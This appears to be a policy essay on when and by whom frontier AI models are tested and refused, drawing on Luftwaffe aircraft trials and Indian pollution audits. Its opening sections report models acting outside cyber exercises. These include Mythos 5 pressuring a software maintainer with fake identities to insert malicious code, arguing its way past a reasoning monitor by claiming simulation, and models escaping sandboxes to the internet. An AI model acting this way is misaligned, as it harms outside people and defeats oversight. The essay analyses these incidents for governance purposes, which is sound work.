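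Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These results came from a simulation, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the rates may be different on real systems.

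The case also exposed a weakness in monitoring. When Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the incidents, they reliably caught the behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### Containment for outside evaluators

Something similar happened in a test run by UK AISI between 25 and 28 July 2026. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Nine involved Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. Human reviewers rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

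Unlike Irregular's environments, this one had internet access by design, so that the models could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. The developers' cyber safeguards were turned off. Some faulty instructions made it seem that no permitted solution existed, but Mythos 5 sometimes broke the rules even when it had one. The institute admitted that it had accepted open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

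Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which would usually be strong evidence of a difference, but the runs were not fully independent because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Nobody was watching the runs live. The activity had been going on for three days when a general security alert on 28 July drew attention to unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

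Testing has a possible cost here that the simple model left out. If *h* is the harm a test can be expected to do, society's condition becomes

*sp*(*R* + *H*) > *D* + *h*

Disconnecting the test from the internet makes *h* much smaller, but it may also make the test less realistic, so that it finds fewer flaws and *s* falls too. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published in October, UK AISI adopted the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

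The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports that principle. The researchers repeated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model to recognise where the exercise ends, or to stop there if it does.

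Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day. Both organisations found that newer models behaved much better, but they explained this differently, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, while the institute could not rule out that the newer models were cautious only because they recognised a test.

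An aircraft on trial could also hurt people outside the test programme, and the empty country around Rechlin gave them some protection. An outside evaluator of AI has to provide similar protection by isolating the computers it uses for testing. This makes independent testing more expensive, and a small evaluator may be less able to afford it than the developer.

### Before the staff start using it

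During internal deployment, a misbehaving model could damage the systems that the company uses to build and monitor its successors. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent this.

Anthropic introduced a review for this stage with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Before the model was used more widely as an agent inside the company, staff had 24 hours to look for signs of misalignment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks on a network were hard to test in so short a time.

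The runs that produced the incidents in Irregular's environments took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a 24-hour review could not have completed the longest of them even once. Running hundreds of copies in parallel would give a tester more examples of the first 24 hours but none of what happens later.

The institute concludes that developers should rely mainly on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, with tests before deployment in a supporting role. This is persuasive for faults that take days to appear and that staff can stop in time, but less so for a model that could do serious damage in its first hours of use, or that could mislead its monitors as Mythos 5 did.

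OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, combines the two approaches. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires one review before staff use a model and another before release. During research, OpenAI concentrates on containing the model. Once staff are using it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the main concern is large-scale misuse or misalignment.

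OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live connection, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. This deliberate test revealed the weaknesses to OpenAI before another model used them by accident.

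OpenAI's reviews put a decision before each new commitment, which the Me 210 programme lacked, but they are still internal and do not by themselves involve an outside evaluator.

### Comparing the three points

| Time of test | What a bad result can still change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Training data, rewards, and whether the run continues | The model is unfinished, so later training may remove the fault or add new ones |
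| Before internal deployment | Which staff and systems the model may work with, and how closely the company monitors it | A short review cannot reproduce long tasks inside the company |
| Before release | Safeguards, who gets access, and whether to release the model at all | The training money is gone, and staff may already be relying on the model |

An early test can be worth more than a late one even if it finds fewer flaws. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. A test during training would catch the flaw 40% of the time, and catching it then would save $100 million in retraining and delays. A test before release would catch it 80% of the time, but catching it that late would save only $40 million. The early test is worth $4 million on average and the late one $3.2 million.

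If the two tests miss flaws independently, running both is worth about $5.9 million, because the late test catches many of the flaws the early test misses. If each costs $1 million, the developer should run both. At $2.5 million each, it should run only the early one, since adding the late test is worth just $1.9 million. Harm to outsiders could again reverse that answer. If a flaw does most of its damage after release, the late test is far more valuable to the public than to the company. A flaw that could let a model break out of its training environment has to be found much sooner.

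## Who can refuse, and who can overrule the refusal

Somebody has to act on a test's result, however early the test comes. A testing body may have separate powers to examine a product, report its findings, and refuse the product, which means stopping it from going any further. Rechlin could examine an aircraft and report on it, but only the air ministry could refuse it. The ministry could also order an aircraft that Rechlin had never flown, as it did with the Me 210. It used both powers freely when it chose a dive bomber.

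### The dive bombers

In December 1933 Rechlin tested two Curtiss Hawks, American biplanes that the stunt flyer Ernst Udet had bought with Nazi money. Udet, still a civilian, flew the first near-vertical dives. They left him so exhausted that others had to lift him out of the cockpit, and the pilots who followed fared much the same. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Stuka Story* (1987), the Technical Office rejected the aircraft and steep dive-bombing itself as impractical and dangerous.

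Four months later the ministry gave Arado, Heinkel and Junkers contracts for a heavy dive bomber (Koos 2001, *Heinkel He 118*). Koos wonders whether the rejection was a cover to mislead foreign powers. He has no direct evidence for this, but parts of the Luftwaffe had already committed to dive-bombing by 1933, so the ministry may never have meant the trial to decide the matter.

Heinkel's entry, the He 118, first flew on 14 February 1936. In March the ministry told Heinkel to expect an order for a pre-production series, but mid-month the Technical Office refused to release the material until Rechlin had flown the type. On 23 March the ministry nevertheless approved procurement of the series, more than three months before Rechlin received a He 118. Koos does not explain the change. Releasing material and approving procurement may have been separate steps, so the condition could have formally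 stayed in force. Either way, the planners went ahead without waiting for Rechlin's verdict, and their programme of 26 June listed 147 He 118s, with the first due in August.

The He 118 that reached Rechlin on 3 July was not ready for a fair trial. It had never made a test dive, its dive brakes were too small, and nobody had tried its adjustable propeller at full weight. Heinkel's pilot could therefore show very little at the comparison flights on 11 July, and the Junkers Ju 87 made the better impression.

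By then the ministry had reportedly cancelled the Ju 87 and brought it back. Warbirds Resource Group's *Junkers Ju 87* dates the order to stop development to 9 June and its reversal to 10 June. Udet, who had joined the Luftwaffe in January, was just taking over the Technical Office. He favoured the Ju 87, but Wolfram von Richthofen, the office's head of development, thought it underpowered.

This page relies on popular histories and Wikipedia, and Koos does not mention the episode. Other dates are at least consistent with it. WW2DB's *9 Jun 1936* puts Udet's appointment on the day of the supposed order, and Air & Space Forces Magazine puts it a day later. The programme of 26 June included 144 Ju 87s, so any order to stop the aircraft had lapsed by then. If the story is true, the ministry dropped the Ju 87 and reinstated it a month before Rechlin compared the two types. Udet's appointment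 as head of the office could explain that reversal, but no new test result could.

On 27 July Udet flew a He 118 himself at Heinkel's works. He ignored the limits on its propeller, lost first the propeller and then the entire tail in a dive, and escaped by parachute. Air & Space Forces Magazine places the crash in June and treats it as the end of the contest. Koos is more reliable because he worked from flight reports and pilots' logbooks. The July date also fits Charles Lindbergh's visit to Heinkel that day, since the American aviator's tour of Germany began only in late July. The magazine also dates Richthofen's departure for the German force in Spain to 10 June, more than a month before the Spanish Civil War began.

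The crash did not settle the contest either. Heinkel and Rechlin kept flying the remaining prototypes into the autumn, with continuing problems in the tail and control surfaces. In October the Technical Office still planned to build the He 118, but only from 1938, after the Ju 87. It said the delay was because the aircraft was not ready for series production and the documents for licensed production were missing. The ministry did not decide to let the programme run out until January 1937. Koos concludes that Heinkel lost because it took too long to get the aircraft ready for production.

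So testing informed that decision, even though Rechlin could not make it. The concern about the tail proved justified in April 1938, when a He 118 that Heinkel had sold to the Japanese navy crashed during a dive test because its wooden tail broke, killing the pilot.

Overruling a refusal can be the right decision. The Ju 87 bombed accurately in the German attacks on Poland and France, as its buyers wanted. But it was slow, as Richthofen had warned, and British fighters shot down so many in 1940 that Göring had to restrict its use. Udet's enthusiasm for dive bombing did more obvious damage to the He 177, a heavy bomber that had to be able to dive until Göring withdrew the requirement in September 1942, nearly five years after Heinkel had learned of it.

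### A fighter chosen from drawings

In September 1944 the German leadership adopted the Heinkel He 162, a small, cheap jet known as the *Volksjäger* (people's fighter), before there was an aircraft to test. A British intelligence report reproduced on the web page *He 162A-2* (Felkin, 1945) describes the decision, based on captured papers and the interrogation of senior officers. The drawings were ready in November and the first two aircraft flew in December. The jet reportedly went straight from the drawing board into production, without a "prototype in the accepted sense". On 10 December, four days after the first flight, a wing failed during a demonstration for officials, killing Heinkel's pilot.

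Adolf Galland, who commanded the fighter arm, told his interrogators that he heard nothing of the plan to build the He 162 until late that summer. He then objected to its short range, light armament and poor view from the cockpit. He was overruled at Göring's meeting after the production planners argued that the factories chosen for the He 162 could not switch to the larger Messerschmitt Me 262. In this account, the fighter arm could not refuse an aircraft it would have to fly, and the test stations had no part in the decision.

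According to a story in the report, Malz, an engineer in the ministry's development department, supposedly said that technical documents were missing when three officials made their decisive presentation to Göring. In the story, he had a film expert make fake pictures for them of the He 162 flying above the clouds and performing a roll, months before the aircraft existed.

Malz's statement is weak evidence. It comes from a document that only purports to record his interrogation, which the British found in the possession of Messerschmitt's chairman. Messerschmitt had apparently collected such papers to show that the Me 262 was better and to defend itself against later blame. The report carries a warning that nobody had verified the statements in it. The more modest claim, that the leadership chose the aircraft before anyone had flown it, doesn't depend on Malz.

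Willy Messerschmitt had an obvious interest in opposing a rival's aircraft, but his October 1944 memorandum on Heinkel's He 162 contained arguments that anyone could check. He estimated that the first aircraft in a new series took about seven times the normal working hours, and that the tools and jigs for the He 162 would take another 2.5 million hours. He correctly saw no chance of having large numbers in service by the spring of 1945. By then the men behind the project were blaming one another. Karl-Otto Saur, who ran the fighter programme, blamed Carl Frydag, an industry official who also worked for Heinkel, and Frydag blamed Saur and the ministry.

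### The only customer

The ministry's power to refuse came mainly from being practically the only domestic buyer of combat aircraft, though it also allotted material and had a say in exports. When it lost interest in the He 118, Heinkel sold seven pre-production aircraft to the ministry at 233,200 marks each and three more to Japan. At that price, the other 140 in the June programme would have brought in nearly 33 million marks, though a long series would probably have been cheaper per aircraft.

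A sole buyer can refuse a product by not ordering it. It needs no law, does not have to prove anything, and hears an appeal only if it wants to. This made it equally easy for the ministry to refuse an aircraft and for the next official to change the decision.

No customer of an AI developer has comparable power. Suppose a developer expects $10 billion in revenue from a model, 2% of it from the government. If the government refuses to buy the model until the developer makes it safer, the developer stands to lose $200 million, so it will give up the contract if the changes would cost $300 million. A government that was the only customer could insist on changes costing almost $10 billion. Since governments buy only a small share of what AI companies sell, they need a law, a voluntary agreement or some other leverage over the developer to stop a release.

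The main arrangements as of December 2026 are below. Two are only proposals: the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who decides | What justifies a refusal | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer; AI Office or its experts | European Commission | A restriction must be necessary and appropriate | EU courts |
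| US voluntary agreements | CAISI and other agencies | Developer | Whatever the developer finds convincing | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Licensed private evaluators | Secretary of Commerce | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Administrative hearing, then federal courts |
| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | Registered private evaluators | Federal court, on Commerce's petition | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm | Higher federal courts |
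| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | The state can seek fines for breaches but cannot refuse a model | State courts, over fines |
| China's release rules | Developer, then officials | Cyberspace Administration | Failure to meet the security requirements | Administrative review or courts |
| US government purchasing | Agency or testers it chooses | Agency | Failure to meet the terms of the tender | Government Accountability Office or Court of Federal Claims |

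### Europe's power over the market

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the developer to restrict its sale or withdraw it. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

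The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, over break-ins by their agents during cybersecurity tests.

The Act may not cover those tests, however, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption puts the companies' tests outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

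The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a trial conducted outside the laboratory to gather data, and these agents were supposed to stay inside a simulation. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can act against a dangerous model on the market but has much less power over the earlier stages, when the incidents occurred.

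### American agreements and bills

American testers still depend on the developers' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first federal testing agreements in August 2024. In June 2026 Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Even after a bad review, the developer decides whether to release the model, whereas Rechlin reported to a customer that could refuse to pay.

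The FRONTIER Act would give the government a power of refusal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees that day and had taken no further step by September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models.

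The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, sets two standards. A licensed private evaluator judges whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. The Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order only if a catastrophic risk is present or impending. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and in which a model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

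A model could therefore fail the evaluator's test without giving the Secretary grounds for an emergency order. In that case the developer has 14 days to describe its corrections, and the evaluator has another seven to judge whether they are adequate. The developer must send a report containing that judgment to a new Under Secretary for AI Security within 30 days of receiving the assessment. If the evaluator thinks the danger is imminent, it must refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours.

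The evaluator would have the same two powers as Rechlin, to examine and to report. A referral is a request that the Secretary consider an order, and the Secretary doesn't have to issue one. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. This means the Secretary, a political appointee, could stop a model against the advice of the government's own specialist.

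The Secretary could order a company to suspend a model's development, internal use or release, or to restrict the model only for certain users and purposes. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover later versions made by modifying the same model. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations could receive such an order. But only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need regular assessments by licensed evaluators, so the Secretary might have to act against a smaller company without one.

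The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the limits on an order and how a developer could challenge one. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, expires after 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

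Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold for harm, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) states that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would again have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

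The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would need to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

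Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. His objection is fair but a little overstated, because Commerce must first show an imminent risk of mass harm, which the court could hardly ignore. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

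Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill, saying it translated the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company has since promised to rewrite part of it.

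Congress has other proposals before it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies. A House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The proposals would assign the decision to different officials, but all of them would give the power to refuse to the government rather than the tester.

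### State laws, China and public purchasing

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation but cannot withhold approval of a model, because the law does not require models to be approved. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed SB 315.

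The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override much of these laws. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. If Congress replaces the states' powers with a federal power that is hard to use, nobody may be able to refuse a model in time.

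China checks many models before public release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a public AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm. The developer runs the tests or hires a firm to run them, and officials at the Cyberspace Administration review the results.

A Chinese technical standard of 2024 required at least 90% of 1,000 sampled answers to be acceptable, and required the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. These pass marks are easy to apply, but the standard dealt largely with content, including political content that the government forbids, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The 2023 rules also leave out models that a company uses only internally. A developer can seek administrative review of a refusal or sue, but it would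 be opposing the authority whose approval it needs for its next product.

A government agency can require tests in its tender and reject a model that fails them. An American company that thinks the agency broke the rules can protest to the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims. The developer can still sell a rejected model to everyone else, so purchasing rules protect the agency much better than they protect the public.

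A customer can also use its buying power for reasons unrelated to test results. In early 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

### The case against a veto

One objection to giving anyone a veto is that tests produce false alarms. Suppose one model in 100 is seriously dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

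Even so, it may be right to stop a model after such an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm that stopping it would prevent, and *B* the benefit lost if the model is actually safe. Stopping it is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If a 45-day stop would cost $500 million and a dangerous model would do $5 billion of harm, the government should act when *p* exceeds about 9%. The alarm is probably false, but its 15% chance of being right is enough to justify a stop. This assumes the developer can repair the fault within the 45 days. Otherwise, the stop would only postpone the harm.

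A longer stop needs stronger evidence. If the same model stayed off the market for a year, the lost benefit would grow to about $4 billion, and the threshold would rise to roughly 45%. This is a good reason to allow a short order on preliminary evidence and require a fuller finding for a longer one, as the FRONTIER Act does. A court that required proof of danger on the balance of probabilities would be using a 50% threshold, which is right only when *B* and *H* are equal.

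Both *H* and *B* are hard to estimate, especially for a kind of disaster that has never happened. An official who expects to be blamed for a catastrophe but not for a delayed product will tend to exaggerate *H*. The developer has the opposite incentive. A hearing lets both sides challenge the estimates, and an order limited to a dangerous use keeps *B* small.

A separate objection is that even a correct refusal causes delay, which gives competitors time to advance. A country that stops its own developers may let foreign ones take the lead, and an order against a company does little about a foreign open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But a veto that applies only after a serious warning would not affect most releases, and a government can apply the same rule to foreign companies that sell in its market.

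Delay can also weaken the veto. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and any dispute is settled afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce has to win the dispute before the order takes effect. This gives the developer better protection against a mistaken order, but it is badly suited to a danger that the law describes as imminent.

The hardest objection to answer is that a government could use a veto to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department gives developers some reason to worry about this. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce the rules against everyone. Udet's reported rescue of the Ju 87 suggests a more ordinary danger, that a new official prefers a different product.

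Independent courts, written reasons and expiry dates would limit such abuse. The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official could not avoid the hearing by using a more convenient law. Congress would receive a copy of every order, which would make it harder for officials to deny responsibility later, as the men behind the He 162 did.

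These protections work best against an official who wrongly stops a model. If a Secretary leaves a favoured company alone, there is no order for a court to review. The bill would partly remedy this by requiring very large developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular assessment within 30 days. The public could then learn that an evaluator had found serious weaknesses, unless the company had removed those passages on grounds such as national security or trade secrecy.

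## Whom the testers answer to and who pays them

Publishing an assessment helps the public only if the evaluator was free to write an honest one. That depends on who can give the evaluator orders, replace its head, cut its budget or hire a different evaluator next time. Rechlin belonged to a ministry that kept rearranging the chain of command above its test stations, although it had no clients to lose.

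### The test command, 1934 to 1945

In 1934 the air ministry set up a single command for the stations, headquartered at Rechlin. The commander also ran the Rechlin station and had authority over the head of Travemünde. He answered to the head of LC II, one of the three departments of the Technical Office. Wolfram von Richthofen took over LC II that June.

The department's official name was *Prüfwesen*, or testing, according to the Bundesarchiv. But LC II also issued development programmes for new aircraft, and other accounts call Richthofen the office's head of development. He was therefore responsible both for getting new aircraft designed and for testing them. The army had used the word *Prüfwesen* just as loosely in 1927, when its own group of that name controlled both the testers at Rechlin and several development offices disguised as civilian engineering firms.

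| Period | Whom the stations answered to | What the ministry had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 to December 1936 | Their commander, under the head of LC II | It gave the stations a common head |
| December 1936 to May 1938 | Ernst Udet, chief of the Technical Office | It removed LC II from the chain and added development to the stations' tasks |
| May 1938 to autumn 1941 | Udet, through a separate commandant at each station | Udet abolished the commander's post |
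| Autumn 1941 to July 1944 | A new commander, Major Petersen, under the chief of the Technical Office | It restored the post and had Petersen work closely with the development departments |
| July 1944 to 1945 | Petersen, under the chief of technical air armament | It moved the command to the Luftwaffe's general staff and, near the end, to the replacement air force |

Udet's job also grew in February 1939, when he became responsible for all aircraft technology and for meeting the Luftwaffe's entire demand for equipment, while remaining chief of the Technical Office. A critical test report therefore went to the man who would have to explain any shortage of aircraft. The testers' move to the general staff in 1944 brought them closer to the people who would use the aircraft.

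### The years without a commander

The stations had no common commander from May 1938 to the autumn of 1941. In the autumn of 1938 the ministry ordered the Me 210 in bulk and brought forward mass production of the He 177. It stopped the Me 210 only a few months after restoring the commander's post. This timing is consistent with Udet's reorganisation having caused both mistakes, but does not prove that it did.

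However, the ministry also committed to aircraft early when the stations had a commander, and no commander ever had the power to refuse an aircraft. The ministry approved a series of He 118s in March 1936, before Rechlin had flown one. Petersen had been in office for nearly three years when the leadership chose the He 162 from drawings.

The ministry had warnings about the Me 210, but Schmoll writes that it watched more or less idly for over two years. Nobody can know whether a forceful commander would have made Udet listen.

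Too much else changed in late 1941 to credit the new commander with the improvement. Schmoll reports that Milch removed about 2,000 of the office's 4,000 staff within months of Udet's suicide that November. Milch also told Ernst Heinkel, whose He 177 was in trouble, that two industrialists and a ministry engineer would soon hang in the ministry's courtyard. Germany was already fighting the Soviet Union, and in December it declared war on the United States. Any of this could have made the ministry stricter with manufacturers.

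In 1942 Göring ordered a judicial inquiry into Udet's office. After months of interviews, the judges concluded that Udet had neglected his duties and given the office no leadership. This suggests that poor management did more damage than the way the office was organised. But the inquiry covered only 1939 to 1941, which left out the orders of autumn 1938, and Udet was convenient to blame because he was dead. The presiding judge advised against prosecuting three of Udet's subordinates because a trial would only help the enemy.

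Historians cannot isolate the effect of the chain of command, because they have only one air force to study and many other things changed at the same time. An experiment on pollution auditors in India provides better evidence of how a tester's position affects its reports.

### Auditors who could not lose their clients

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factories choose and pay the auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when factories no longer choose or pay their auditors.

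Under the ordinary system, the state's pollution regulator certified the auditors and could strike them off for inaccurate reports. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

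The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
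- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old system. Their readings for particulates (dust and soot from boiler chimneys) were very different from the auditors'.

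| Particulate readings under the old system | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Auditors were evidently inventing figures that were within the legal limit but not suspiciously far below it. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The effect is six times its standard error, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it.

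Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 in the second year), and they reported higher pollution at factories that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate is only just over two standard errors from zero, and it shrinks if the most extreme readings are capped. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

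The likely reason is that the regulator punished large violations far more often than small ones. Factories at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity or water in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for those less than 50% above the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Why the changes worked together

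Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's contribution. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus mattered. A simple calculation shows why the changes should reinforce one another.

Suppose that a lenient report is worth *G* to an auditor in future business, that there is a chance *q* of somebody exposing it, and that exposure costs the auditor *F*. Honesty pays when

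*qF* > *G*

Random assignment lowers *G*, because a pleased client cannot rehire the auditor. Rechecks raise *q*. Better pay raises *F*, because the auditor has more to lose if the regulator strikes it off. Better pay alone would do little, because an auditor who is never checked can take the money without changing how it works.

If an AI evaluator could win another $1 million contract by writing a lenient report, and a recheck would expose the leniency 20% of the time, the penalty for exposure would have to exceed $5 million for honesty to be more profitable. If the developer had no say in who got the next contract, the gain from leniency might fall to $100,000, and a penalty of just over $500,000 would be enough.

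The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to other industries, and two years may have been too short for auditors and engineers to start colluding. Pollution is also easier to recheck than many properties of an AI model, because the law sets a limit and the instruments are standard. Two honest AI evaluators may get different scores because one is better at eliciting what the model can do. But a second evaluator can test an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

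The study is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt the results, even when the auditors are licensed, but it isn't evidence that AI evaluators falsify their results. AI evaluators work for a few closely watched companies and have reputations to protect, though Duflo and colleagues note that reputation did not keep American credit rating agencies reliable either.

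### The Pentagon's test office

Government testers don't need to win clients, but they can have a similar conflict of interest. The American army, navy and air force test weapons that they want to buy. Congress worried that the services were testing inadequately and that it was not getting the information it needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

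The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to an August 2026 letter by congressional critics of recent cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

In *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, explains that operational testing assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. The Luftwaffe's special trial units had much the same purpose from 1941.

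The armed services still run most of these tests. DOT&E approves the plans, observes the tests and writes its own assessment. A major weapon cannot normally go into full production until the director of DOT&E has reported on it, but the director cannot forbid production.

The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent. The president can also dismiss the director, but must tell Congress why. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so a Secretary who dislikes a report cannot simply keep it from Congress. Congress has its own interests, because many members have weapons factories in their districts, but it does not have to defend the Defense Department's past decisions.

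### Does testing cause delay?

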